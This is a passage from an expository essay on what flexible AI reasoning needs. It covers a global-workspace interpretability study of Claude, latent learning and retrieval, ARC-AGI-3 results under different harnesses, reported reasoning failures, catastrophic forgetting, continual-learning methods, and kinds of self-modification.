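Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar structure in Claude, the family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with one sign of conscious access in people, the ability to put a thought into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the network's internal state at one layer would affect the words it produces, either immediately or later. If h_ℓ is the list of numbers that represents this state after layer ℓ, the average effect on the final layer is

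J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

where E stands for an average over positions in 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score from

W J_ℓ h_ℓ

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for words. Because of the averaging, a high score means that the model is generally ready to express an idea, even if it is not about to do so. The researchers use the name J-space for whatever a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can represent.

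Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-space contained "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping the unstated item in this way produced the answer that matched the new item 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also split the model's representation of the unstated item into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part made up only 10% to 15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest.

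A workspace should make the same item available for many uses. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. But over 192 trials with 16 kinds of question, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures involved items that the lens had barely detected before the swap, so the model may represent them in a form the lens misses or process them elsewhere.

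In another experiment, which bears more directly on relevance, the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65" but not where the model broke its lines. The question had brought into the J-space information that the model was already using to place line breaks.

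Removing the ten strongest J-space components at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. It had practically no effect on multiple-choice exam questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

The J-space also has some of the structure of a workspace. It carries meaningful content only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, seems to specialise in relaying the J-space's contents. In one test, the researchers inserted an idea into the J-space while the model read a prompt, and asked the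 model whether it noticed anything. It reported the idea 54% of the time, but only 9% with those heads disabled.

### What the workspace leaves unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has everything Baars described. They found no clearly separate specialists. Information also passes through the layers only once, whereas a brain's workspace relies on signals that travel back and forth. The lens can only name ideas that correspond to a single token. Its output is an unstructured list, so a readout of "cook", "cleaner" and "poison" would not show who poisoned whom.

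Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, consider the discovery a landmark but point out further differences. In a brain, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden jump in activity that happens fully or not at all. Gurnee's team found something similar when they gave the model a blend of two country names. The early layers represented the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the model settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated in the model.

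*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from other researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he is less sure about its finer details and offers no strong opinion on whether it amounts to a global workspace. Four researchers from two non-profits, Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities, call the case for a workspace "not conclusive".

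Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, which is the most important gap for a reasoner that has to find relevant facts. Their experiments show that the current question strongly influences what enters, but nobody knows what would bring in chlorine when the question is how to freshen a drain.

Nanda's work suggests that when a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it looks up much of what it knows about Jordan as soon as it reaches his name, including basketball and Chicago, before it can tell which facts it will need. Attention later picks out the sport. A model reading "vinegar" might likewise load "acid", "sour" and "salad" and choose among them later. The model therefore doesn't have to search all of its memory, because only facts linked to something in the text become candidates. But it also can't select a fact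 that nothing in the text leads to.

The J-space gives some support to two rival views of flexibility. Nobody designed it, so a general learning process can evidently produce a shared format for intermediate results. But designers of architectures such as Soar had long considered such a format necessary, and its emergence in training suggests they were right that it is useful.

### Rats that learn before they are thirsty

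Dehaene and Naccache also observe that Claude lacks a lasting episodic memory. A workspace can broadcast only what some process supplies to it, and human memory can supply a particular experience from years ago, even one that seemed unimportant at the time.

Rats can do something similar. Experiments by Hugh Blodgett in 1929, which the psychologist Edward Tolman later extended, showed that rats learn things about a maze that they have no use for at the time. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water they pass, but if experimenters put them back when they are thirsty, they hurry to the water. Psychologists call this latent learning, a concept Blodgett introduced.

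*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks usually fail to learn this way. Its formal sketch starts with an experience x, a current task t and the right response f(x, t). For an artificial agent in a maze, x could be everything it sees on a walk, and t could be an instruction to find a blue pyramid. For another task t′, such as finding a red sphere the agent walked past, the right response would have been f(x, t′).

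If a network learns by predicting each item in the sequence x, t, f(x, t), it minimises

L = −log p(x) − log p(t | x) − log p(f(x, t) | x, t)

The first term of L trains the network to reproduce the experience x, the second to predict the task, and the third to give the right response to that task. No term trains it to compute f(x, t′), the response to a later task t′. Lampinen and colleagues therefore predict that the network will often fail at t′ when x is not in the input, even if it can recite x from memory and can easily do t′ when x is in the input. They connect this to the reversal curse, where the later task is the same question asked backwards.

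### Four tests of latent learning

One of their tests used 4,096 invented codebooks, each of which assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the researchers included some pairs only in the lists. After training, the network could recite these pairs and could use them if the list was in its input, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode a message with them from memory.

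The researchers then tried adding an episodic memory. During both training and testing, they gave the network at least one past document or episode containing the necessary information as part of its input, usually along with some irrelevant ones.

| Test | What training had left unused | From weights alone | With the right episode in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Pairs that appeared in lists but never in encoded messages | Near zero | High |
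| Simple reversals | 200 relations that appeared in only one direction | Near zero | High |
| Invented categories and properties | Reversals, two-step inferences and facts implied by a category | Fairly good when associations gave clues, worse without them | Slightly better, mainly when there were few clues |
| Mazes | Five of 20 objects in each maze, often passed but never a goal | Low | Clearly higher, but far from perfect |

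The network could recite the unused information, so its weights had stored it, but in a form that a particular cue brought out. Reciting a list trains the network to produce a pair when given the start of that list. Encoding trains it to produce a pair when given a message, and a pair that appears only in lists never gets this training. In the same way, a chemistry exam trains a student to recall chlorine when asked about sodium hypochlorite, but nothing in the exam connects that answer to a smelly drain.

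Retrieving the whole experience avoids this problem because the network can read the relevant text instead of relying on stored knowledge. Nobody has to predict a lesson's uses when it is learned. The alternative is to work out possible uses in advance and train on those as well. With 1,000 lessons and 1,000 possible later questions about each, this would require a million examples, most of which would never be needed, whereas an episodic memory would store only the 1,000 lessons. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to complement each other.

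Retrieval also depended on the networks first learning to use one part of their input to work out another. In the reversal test, they practiced this on some training documents that contained a relation in both directions. Without those documents, accuracy on the unused relations was only about 12%, even though the right episode was in the input. In the codebook test, removing the comparable documents left accuracy at about 6%. Adding only irrelevant episodes did not help much either, so the benefit came from the episodes' content rather than the extra text.

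A network relying on its weights does better when associations point to the answer. If it has learned that eagles are birds and that other birds have wings, it may correctly answer that eagles have wings without having learned that exact fact. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that association may also explain why the model answered in German when a prompt mentioned only the company behind the Pangolin chatbot. Ordinary text also links bleach, vinegar and chlorine often enough for association to suffice, so the researchers' argument applies most strongly to combinations that few people have written about.

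### Who finds the episode?

In all these tests, the researchers used oracle retrieval, meaning they knew which episode contained the answer and put it in the input. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the hard problem of retrieving the right memory. The results show what a network could do with the relevant experience, but not whether any practical system would find it.

Poor search can greatly reduce a model's performance. Suppose a model gives the right warning 90% of the time when the relevant lesson is in its input, and never otherwise. If its search finds that lesson in 30% of cases, it will give the right warning in only 27%. Making perfect use of the lessons it finds would add three percentage points, while finding the lesson every time would add 63.

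Current systems usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. In a common version, the program turns the request and each document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose lists are most similar to the request's. This is fast, even with a million documents, because the program compares them only with the request and not with each other. It works well when the request and the answer share a subject. Similarity is least reliable when the question needs knowledge from another domain. For example, a question about freshening a drain resembles other household tips much more than it resembles a lesson on hypochlorite.

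A scaffold can narrow the search by starting from the things in the situation. Bleach, vinegar, water and a metal pipe make six pairs, and a program could search for what happens when the two things in each pair come into contact. It is practical to run all six searches, and one of them finds the danger. The method works only if someone has already decided that contact between substances is a kind of relation worth checking. It would miss a danger of another kind, such as a landlord's rule against pouring anything down the drain.

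### Distraction in a long input

Models can now read very long inputs, so a designer might hope to skip the search and supply every document that could conceivably help. Attention then has to find the relevant passage. In a transformer, each position gives every earlier one a score, and attention converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the right item scores δ higher than each of n irrelevant ones, its share is

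1 / (1 + n e^(−δ))

With a lead of δ = 7, the right item gets 92% of the attention when there are 100 irrelevant items, 10% when there are 10,000, and 0.1% when there are a million. Its lead has to grow with the logarithm of n, the number of irrelevant items, to keep its share constant. Close competitors reduce that share more than length does. Three items that score only 1 point lower, such as other facts about bleach, cut the right item's share to 48%, even if nothing else is in the input. A real model has many attention heads and layers and can learn to produce larger gaps between scores, so these figures describe a difficulty the model faces and don't measure its actual performance.

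In Allen-Zhu's experiments, the largest transformers lost most of their limited ability to link two sentences when he scattered unrelated text among them. Lampinen's networks handled a few irrelevant episodes, but they had trained with such episodes and were never given more than seven in total.

More capable models can also miss the necessary fact in very short inputs, as most did on the car-wash question in February 2026. Its one distracting detail, the distance of 50 metres, would settle most questions about whether to walk or drive. The detail fitted that familiar kind of question so well that most of the models answered the familiar question instead of the one asked.

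Unrelated material may get in the way partly because the J-space can hold only a little at once. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were detectable in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Words from a single category could stay much longer, but a change of category, such as from animals to colours, cleared most of them within a few words. The model could hold two simple ideas while copying a sentence, but had trouble with a multi-step calculation when it also had to think about something else.

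Attention can reach every earlier position in the input, so the model can still recover an item that has dropped out of the J-space. If someone mentions bleaching the drain and then discusses recipes for an hour, the remark is still available. But when vinegar comes up, something about it has to direct attention back to the bleach.

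## Can a learner master unfamiliar problems and keep what it learns?

A reasoner can only recall what it has already learned. If the man at the sink had never heard that bleach reacts with acid, searching his memory would not have helped. He would have had to find out from a label, a teacher or an accident. A flexible system therefore also has to solve unfamiliar problems with little experience and remember what it found.

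### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires it. A developer can produce a high score at chess by building in knowledge of the game or by supplying millions of practice games. Neither shows that the system could learn something else. Leaving out several weights and averages, his measure for one task is

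intelligence ∝ (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the learner has practised. Suppose two trainees score 90% on a test of which cleaning products are safe to mix. One had a chemistry degree and studied 200 examples, while the other knew no chemistry and studied 20. They are equally skilled, but the second learned far more efficiently.

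The formula is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge in trillions of words of text. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only an understanding of objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that act on purpose. This knowledge is much like the core knowledge systems that Spelke attributes to infants.

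### A game without instructions

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. The third test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but it isn't told what any of these actions do. The prompt includes the fact that the model is playing a game and the goal of winning, but not what counts as winning.

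A player has to experiment to find out which object it controls, what blocks it and what ends a level. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player who got through those by luck soon gets stuck. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

They also tried to make each game unlike the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Solomonoff's learner detects common structure the same way, by finding one short program that covers two subjects.

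The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a strong human player completed a level in h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap for levels it completes much faster than people do. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

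The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game had to finish it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore represents a capable player who understands the game, and many people would score lower.

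### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation does not publish, rose quickly during 2026:

| Date | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In a five-level game, an agent that completes only the first level, as efficiently as the human baseline, scores 6.7%. Opus 4.6 could therefore have reached 0.5% by doing this in about one game in 13 and completing no levels in the others. The higher scores are more ambiguous. An agent could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing most levels well and never completing the rest.

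The last two rows come from the same model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scaffolds, or harnesses, differ in what they preserve between actions. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning. When the conversation grows long, the adapter uses compaction, which condenses earlier material so that the model can keep using it.

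The difference is large whatever the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the adapter should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from how it keeps and condenses the game's history. However, ARC Prize does not report the effect of each feature separately.

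### What belongs to the model and what to its memory

OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

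Neither setting gives a model hints about the games, unlike scaffolds whose designers build in strategies. To show how far strategies alone can go, the foundation made a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 95.3% on the public games. Such help transfers poorly. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had designed around three other public games, but in another game it scored 0% either way.

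*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of scaffolds from October, separates the test from the system taking it by treating the game's description, the form in which the agent sees the game and the available actions as part of the environment. Changing any of these creates a different test, even if the underlying puzzle is the same. By this standard, the Provider Adapter gives the agent a better memory without changing the test.

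The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores is therefore evidence that architecture matters. With the same weights, Astra scored much higher when it could use more of its earlier work, as designers of systems with explicit working memories would expect. But memory cannot explain all of Astra's success. Sol scored 38.3% with both retained reasoning and compaction, on the easier public games. Astra never scored below 96.7% with the adapter on the harder set, so its training must have made a large difference too.

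Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, since it mentions only memory features. A fairer criticism is that people compared results obtained under different conditions. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a remarkable improvement between consecutive flagship models.

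Astra also seems to have worked out how the games operate instead of trying moves at random. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but says it is unknown how robust the ability is. The notation also gives some support to his opponents, because nobody designed it for these games.

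ARC-AGI-3 leaves part of Chollet's formula uncertain, because it measures experience within a game but can't measure what a model practised beforehand. A company could train its model on millions of similar generated games and raise its score without making the model a more efficient learner. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, deliberately or not. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. To make such preparation harder, the foundation keeps the new test's private games different from the public ones, but it can't inspect a model's training data.

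The test score also excludes the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize explicitly does not claim that Astra is an AGI, even though it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human.

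Other developers have since reported similar scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that result for its own scaffold running Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.16%. The vendor's claim about its own product is hard to weigh without knowing which games the model played and what the scaffold contained. OpenAI has also replaced Astra as its newest model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the November version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments. With the adapter, scores on ARC-AGI-3 have almost no room to improve.

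### Surprising failures on simple tasks

Kaj Sotala argued in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025) that a few simple failures can be more informative than many high scores. He thought that if a system can do advanced mathematics but fails at a task suited to a schoolchild, its training has not produced a general ability to reason.

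One of his tasks was to find the smallest number of moves between two arrangements of a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. He tested several models. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, pieces vanished and reappeared, while four other models made illegal diagonal moves. GPT-4.5's answer described its 30-move solution as "carefully reasoned" and the shortest possible.

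The right answer is 15 moves. The pieces are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 horizontal and vertical steps from their targets, for a total of 15. Each move shifts one piece by one square, so no shorter solution is possible.

When Sotala began by asking Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it suggested a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. As with the car-wash question, the model had the knowledge but did not use it until something in the conversation prompted it to.

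His other examples included:

- a coaching assistant that kept asking several questions at once, despite instructions to ask exactly one;
- a story in which two federal agents, who had the authority to enter a hospital, planned to pose as health inspectors;
- a character who touched an item in her pocket after leaving it in a jacket in the closet;
- OpenAI's o1, which repeatedly lost at noughts and crosses to the same strategy.

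Sotala suspects that a model often finds a familiar pattern and applies it without checking whether it fits. For example, characters investigating a place in secret often go undercover, so the agents did too. Training a model to avoid any of these particular mistakes would be easy, so he writes that future models' success at the tasks he published will provide "zero evidence" that they can reach AGI.

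Publishing a test weakens it, as he says, but doesn't reduce its value to zero. The value of a success depends on how much more likely a general reasoner is to achieve it than a system that only matches patterns. Suppose a general reasoner would solve an unpublished puzzle 90% of the time and a pattern-matcher 30%. A success then triples the odds that the system is general. If developers train on the puzzle after its publication and raise the pattern-matcher's chance to 85%, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.06. That puzzle now provides almost no evidence, but new puzzles of the same kind would still provide some.

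By the same reasoning, the original failures are strong evidence against a model's generality only if a general reasoner would rarely make such mistakes. One reader of the essay tried the sliding puzzle without drawing or copying anything, writing out every thought as a model would. He found the 15-move solution but lost track of the pieces several times. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from having to follow a moving layout in text rather than from the novelty of the problem.

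Other readers compared the failures to optical illusions, which reveal how human vision works without showing that people cannot see. On this view, models could learn to catch such errors through longer reasoning and more feedback. Sotala replied that the mistakes seemed fundamental to how language models reason. But after the discussion, he put the chance that reasoning models would leave his argument intact at 30% at most, down from about 70%.

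Another objection is that the models lacked memory rather than generality. People are often bad at applying a lesson to a problem that looks different, but they can remember the connection once they have worked it out. A model that starts each conversation afresh makes the same mistake again, however well it understood the correction.

Nobody appears to have rerun Sotala's whole list on the models of late 2026. Readers reported in 2025 that o3 and o4-mini had solved the sliding puzzle, o3 by writing a search program. The coaching and fiction tasks have had no comparable retest, so it is unclear whether current models still fail them. The car-wash results show that the underlying fault, giving a familiar answer to a question that only looks familiar, was still common in February 2026.

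ARC-AGI-3 tests Sotala's larger claim better than his own examples now do, because the scored games are private. Sotala said he would change his mind if larger models began to generalise better at the earlier rate. Astra's results are the kind of evidence he asked for, provided it had not trained on very similar games. They are weaker evidence about stories and coaching, which lack a clear signal of progress like reaching the next level in a game.

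### Why new learning can erase old learning

Astra's weights do not change while it plays a game. Everything it learns during the game is in its input, so a new conversation starts without that knowledge unless a scaffold saves some of it. This differs from continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge after initial training without losing what was learned before.

The obvious approach, to keep training the network on whatever it encounters, can make it forget what it learned earlier. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it only on adding two. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the old ones. They called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

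A system with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it rates the danger of using vinegar as

y = w₁ × vinegar + w₂ × bleach

where each ingredient counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Both weights start at zero. The first lesson is that vinegar with bleach has a danger of 1. Training raises both weights equally, to 0.5, and the answer is right. The second lesson is that vinegar by itself, as in a salad, has a danger of 0. Training now lowers w₁ to zero, since only vinegar is present. The salad is safe, but the rating for vinegar with bleach has dropped to 0.5, although nothing in the second lesson contradicted the first.

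In general, training a linear system like this on lesson B changes its answer to A by

Δy_A = η e_B (x_A · x_B)

Here η is the step size, e_B is the error on lesson B, and x_A · x_B measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they don't overlap, learning B doesn't affect A. But transfer depends on the same overlap. A system that has learned about vinegar can apply the lesson to toilet cleaner only if it represents the two as partly alike. The shared representations that cross-domain reasoning needs therefore also cause interference, and removing all overlap would eliminate transfer along with it.

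The two lessons about vinegar are compatible, since weights of 0 and 1 satisfy both. The system can find these weights if it alternates between the lessons. It rates the dangerous mixture at 0.75 after a second round and 0.875 after a third, and the rating keeps approaching 1 with further rounds. It forgot because the lessons came in separate blocks.

### A fast store and a slow one

People usually learn things in sequence without such losses. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. On their theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences and keeps them distinct, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. They proposed that the brain has two learning systems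 because no single one can do both jobs well.

During rest or sleep, the hippocampus replays stored experiences, which gives the neocortex repeated practice at new lessons mixed with old ones. In the vinegar example, replay would turn the two separate blocks into alternating lessons.

McClelland and his colleagues illustrated this with a network that had learned about various animals and plants. Teaching it about penguins was difficult because a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When the researchers trained it only on penguins, it learned about them quickly but became less accurate about other animals. When they mixed penguins with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but retained what it had learned before.

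The theory also fits evidence from brains. After an operation in 1953 removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, the patient H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events but still remembered much of his earlier life. In rats, hippocampal cells that were active together during exploration tend to become active together again during sleep.

The theory implies that an engineer should build three things: a store that can record an event after one exposure, a network that changes slowly, and a way of choosing what to replay. The choice matters because the system can't replay everything. If a system with a million old lessons replayed all of them whenever it learned a new one, 1,000 new lessons would take about a billion repetitions. Replaying 100 old lessons each time would take only 100,000, but most of the old lessons would never be replayed.

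### Teaching a model after training

Several methods published in 2025 aimed to help language models retain what they learn. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on it, such as a list of implications, and is fine-tuned on those notes. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. It is rewarded for notes that lead to better answers, so over several rounds it learns to write more useful ones.

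The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 32.7% before training on the passages and 33.5% after fine-tuning on their text alone. With notes the model wrote before the reward training, accuracy rose to 39.7%, and with notes it wrote afterwards, to 47.0%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The small gain from the original text alone is consistent with the experiments on implanted beliefs, where models had to be trained on a fact in many forms before they could use it.

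SEAL did not prevent forgetting. As the model trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The training rewarded the model for notes that helped with the current passage, but not for retaining what it had already learned.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues addressed this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their network has a large bank of memory slots, and each input uses only a few of them. When the network learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. This reduces the overlap between new lessons and old ones in the formula for interference.

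Researchers taught models new facts and then measured how much their scores fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The scores fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, 71% with an adapter, and 11% with sparse updates, although the models had learned the new facts about equally well. Sparse updates are a large improvement, but if each month of learning caused another 11% loss, only about a quarter of the original score would remain after a year (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25).

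Google researchers proposed a broader redesign in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). Instead of one fast store and one slow one, their network has a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every few words and another only after thousands, so that a passing detail affects the first and a lasting pattern reaches the second. The block that updates every C steps changes its weights θ by

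Δθ = −η Σ ∇L

where the sum adds up the gradients from the last C steps. Conflicting lessons within that period partly cancel out, while consistent ones accumulate.

The Hope model did somewhat better than comparable designs on language modelling and common-sense questions, and could find details in long texts. The networks tested had at most about 1.3 billion parameters. These results show that several speeds of learning can work together, but not that a model can learn from months of use without losing older skills. A slow block retains information longer than a fast one, but it has limited capacity and can still overwrite what it holds.

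### A score of zero for lasting memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) divides long-term memory into two of the ten abilities it scores. Storage is the ability to keep learning new information, and retrieval is the ability to recall knowledge fluently and without inventing it. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to ten percentage points of the total score.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
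|---|---|---|
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |
| Long-term memory storage, out of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval, out of 10 | 4 | 4 |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but neither memory score changed. Both models earned their retrieval points for fluency and lost the rest because they made things up. Newer models have surpassed these two, so the scores are better evidence of uneven progress up to 2025 than of what systems can do now.

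An average can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for everything except storage would score 90%, yet in an office job it would have to learn about the workplace and its customers again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long inputs and document search as ways of compensating for this weakness, not as lasting memory. Someone who builds scaffolds could reasonably object that a person with a good notebook also remembers more. The score of zero for storage depends partly on what counts as part of the system.

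### Changing the weights or keeping notes

Notes avoid interference because writing a new one leaves the others unchanged. A system can store a lesson in a note after a single experience, whereas the method for implanting beliefs needed thousands of documents. People can also read, correct and delete notes.

Notes can move between models. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote down what it learned. A smaller Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 without these notes and 96.42 with them, while producing a third as much text per game. One model's weights could not have been copied into the other this way. But the figures come from a company that sells agent software, and the notes may amount to solutions to the games. A scaffold that replays recorded human moves also scores 100% on this set. A better test of learning would be whether the notes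 help the smaller model on new games.

The best argument for notes is that they can preserve details that nobody knew would be useful, as the stored episodes did in the latent-learning experiments. For example, a learner might later use a record of what the man did at the sink to answer a question about a corroded pipe.

But notes help only once they are in the input. Someone who wrote twenty 100-word notes a day would have 730,000 words after a year. A scaffold would have to search them, and a note headed "chlorine" may not come up when the question is about a smell. Mistakes also persist. One programmer who commented on Sotala's essay had turned off his chatbot's memory because he feared one misunderstanding would contaminate every later conversation.

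The best argument for changing the weights is that the system uses them every time, without first deciding that a lesson is relevant. A model that had thoroughly learned what acids do might notice the danger while planning something else, as a chemist would. Practice can also change how a learner sees a problem. A chess player who has played a thousand games sees the threats at once, without having to consult notes. But a lesson in the weights can go unused too, as the failures on two-hop questions show.

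The theory of complementary learning systems suggests combining stored records with weight training. A scaffold would save each experience, and training would later build the most useful lessons into the weights, mixed with older material to limit forgetting. The original records would stay available for details. The system would still need a rule for choosing which notes to train on. If the rule favours lessons that come up often, as ACT-R's activation does, training will keep covering salad dressing recipes, while rare but important lessons, such as the warning about bleach, will remain only in the notes.

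## Does flexible reasoning require self-modification?

A system's program includes rules for deciding which notes to train on, how to search memory, and when to stop. Adding facts will not fix a faulty rule. A programmer could rewrite the rule, or the system could do so itself, which would be self-modification. Whether a flexible reasoner needs this ability depends on the kind of change it has to make.

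### Four kinds of change

1. The system adds a fact, such as that vinegar is an acid.
2. It turns a solved problem into a lasting skill. Having worked out the danger once, it checks for acids without repeating the reasoning.
3. It edits its own program. For example, it adds a step that looks up every pair of chemicals before it gives household advice.
4. It edits the procedure that makes the edits. It might start keeping a log of which changes to its code helped, and read the log before making the next one.

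A system modifies itself only when it edits its program or the procedure it uses to edit that program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the field by whether a system changes its weights or its scaffold, either of which can hold a fact or a skill.

Flexible reasoning requires adding facts, because the claim starts with a fact that the system has learned, but it does not always require lasting skills. A reasoner that remembers its facts can work out the danger again each time, so it needs the skill only when it doesn't have time to do so. Soar learns such skills through chunking while its architecture stays fixed, so a system can acquire them without self-modification.

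### One machine that can imitate the others

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single fixed machine can do the work of any other. If U is such a machine, p is a program stored in its memory and x is an input, then

U(p, x) = p(x)

Suppose an agent replaces its program p with an improved version q. A system that never changes its own code could store q as data, run it, and give the same answers; the only difference would be how long it took.

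Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, extends this argument to systems that can consult an outside source of answers, such as a teacher. If A is that source, the problems such a system could solve are

C(A) = {D : D ≤_T A}

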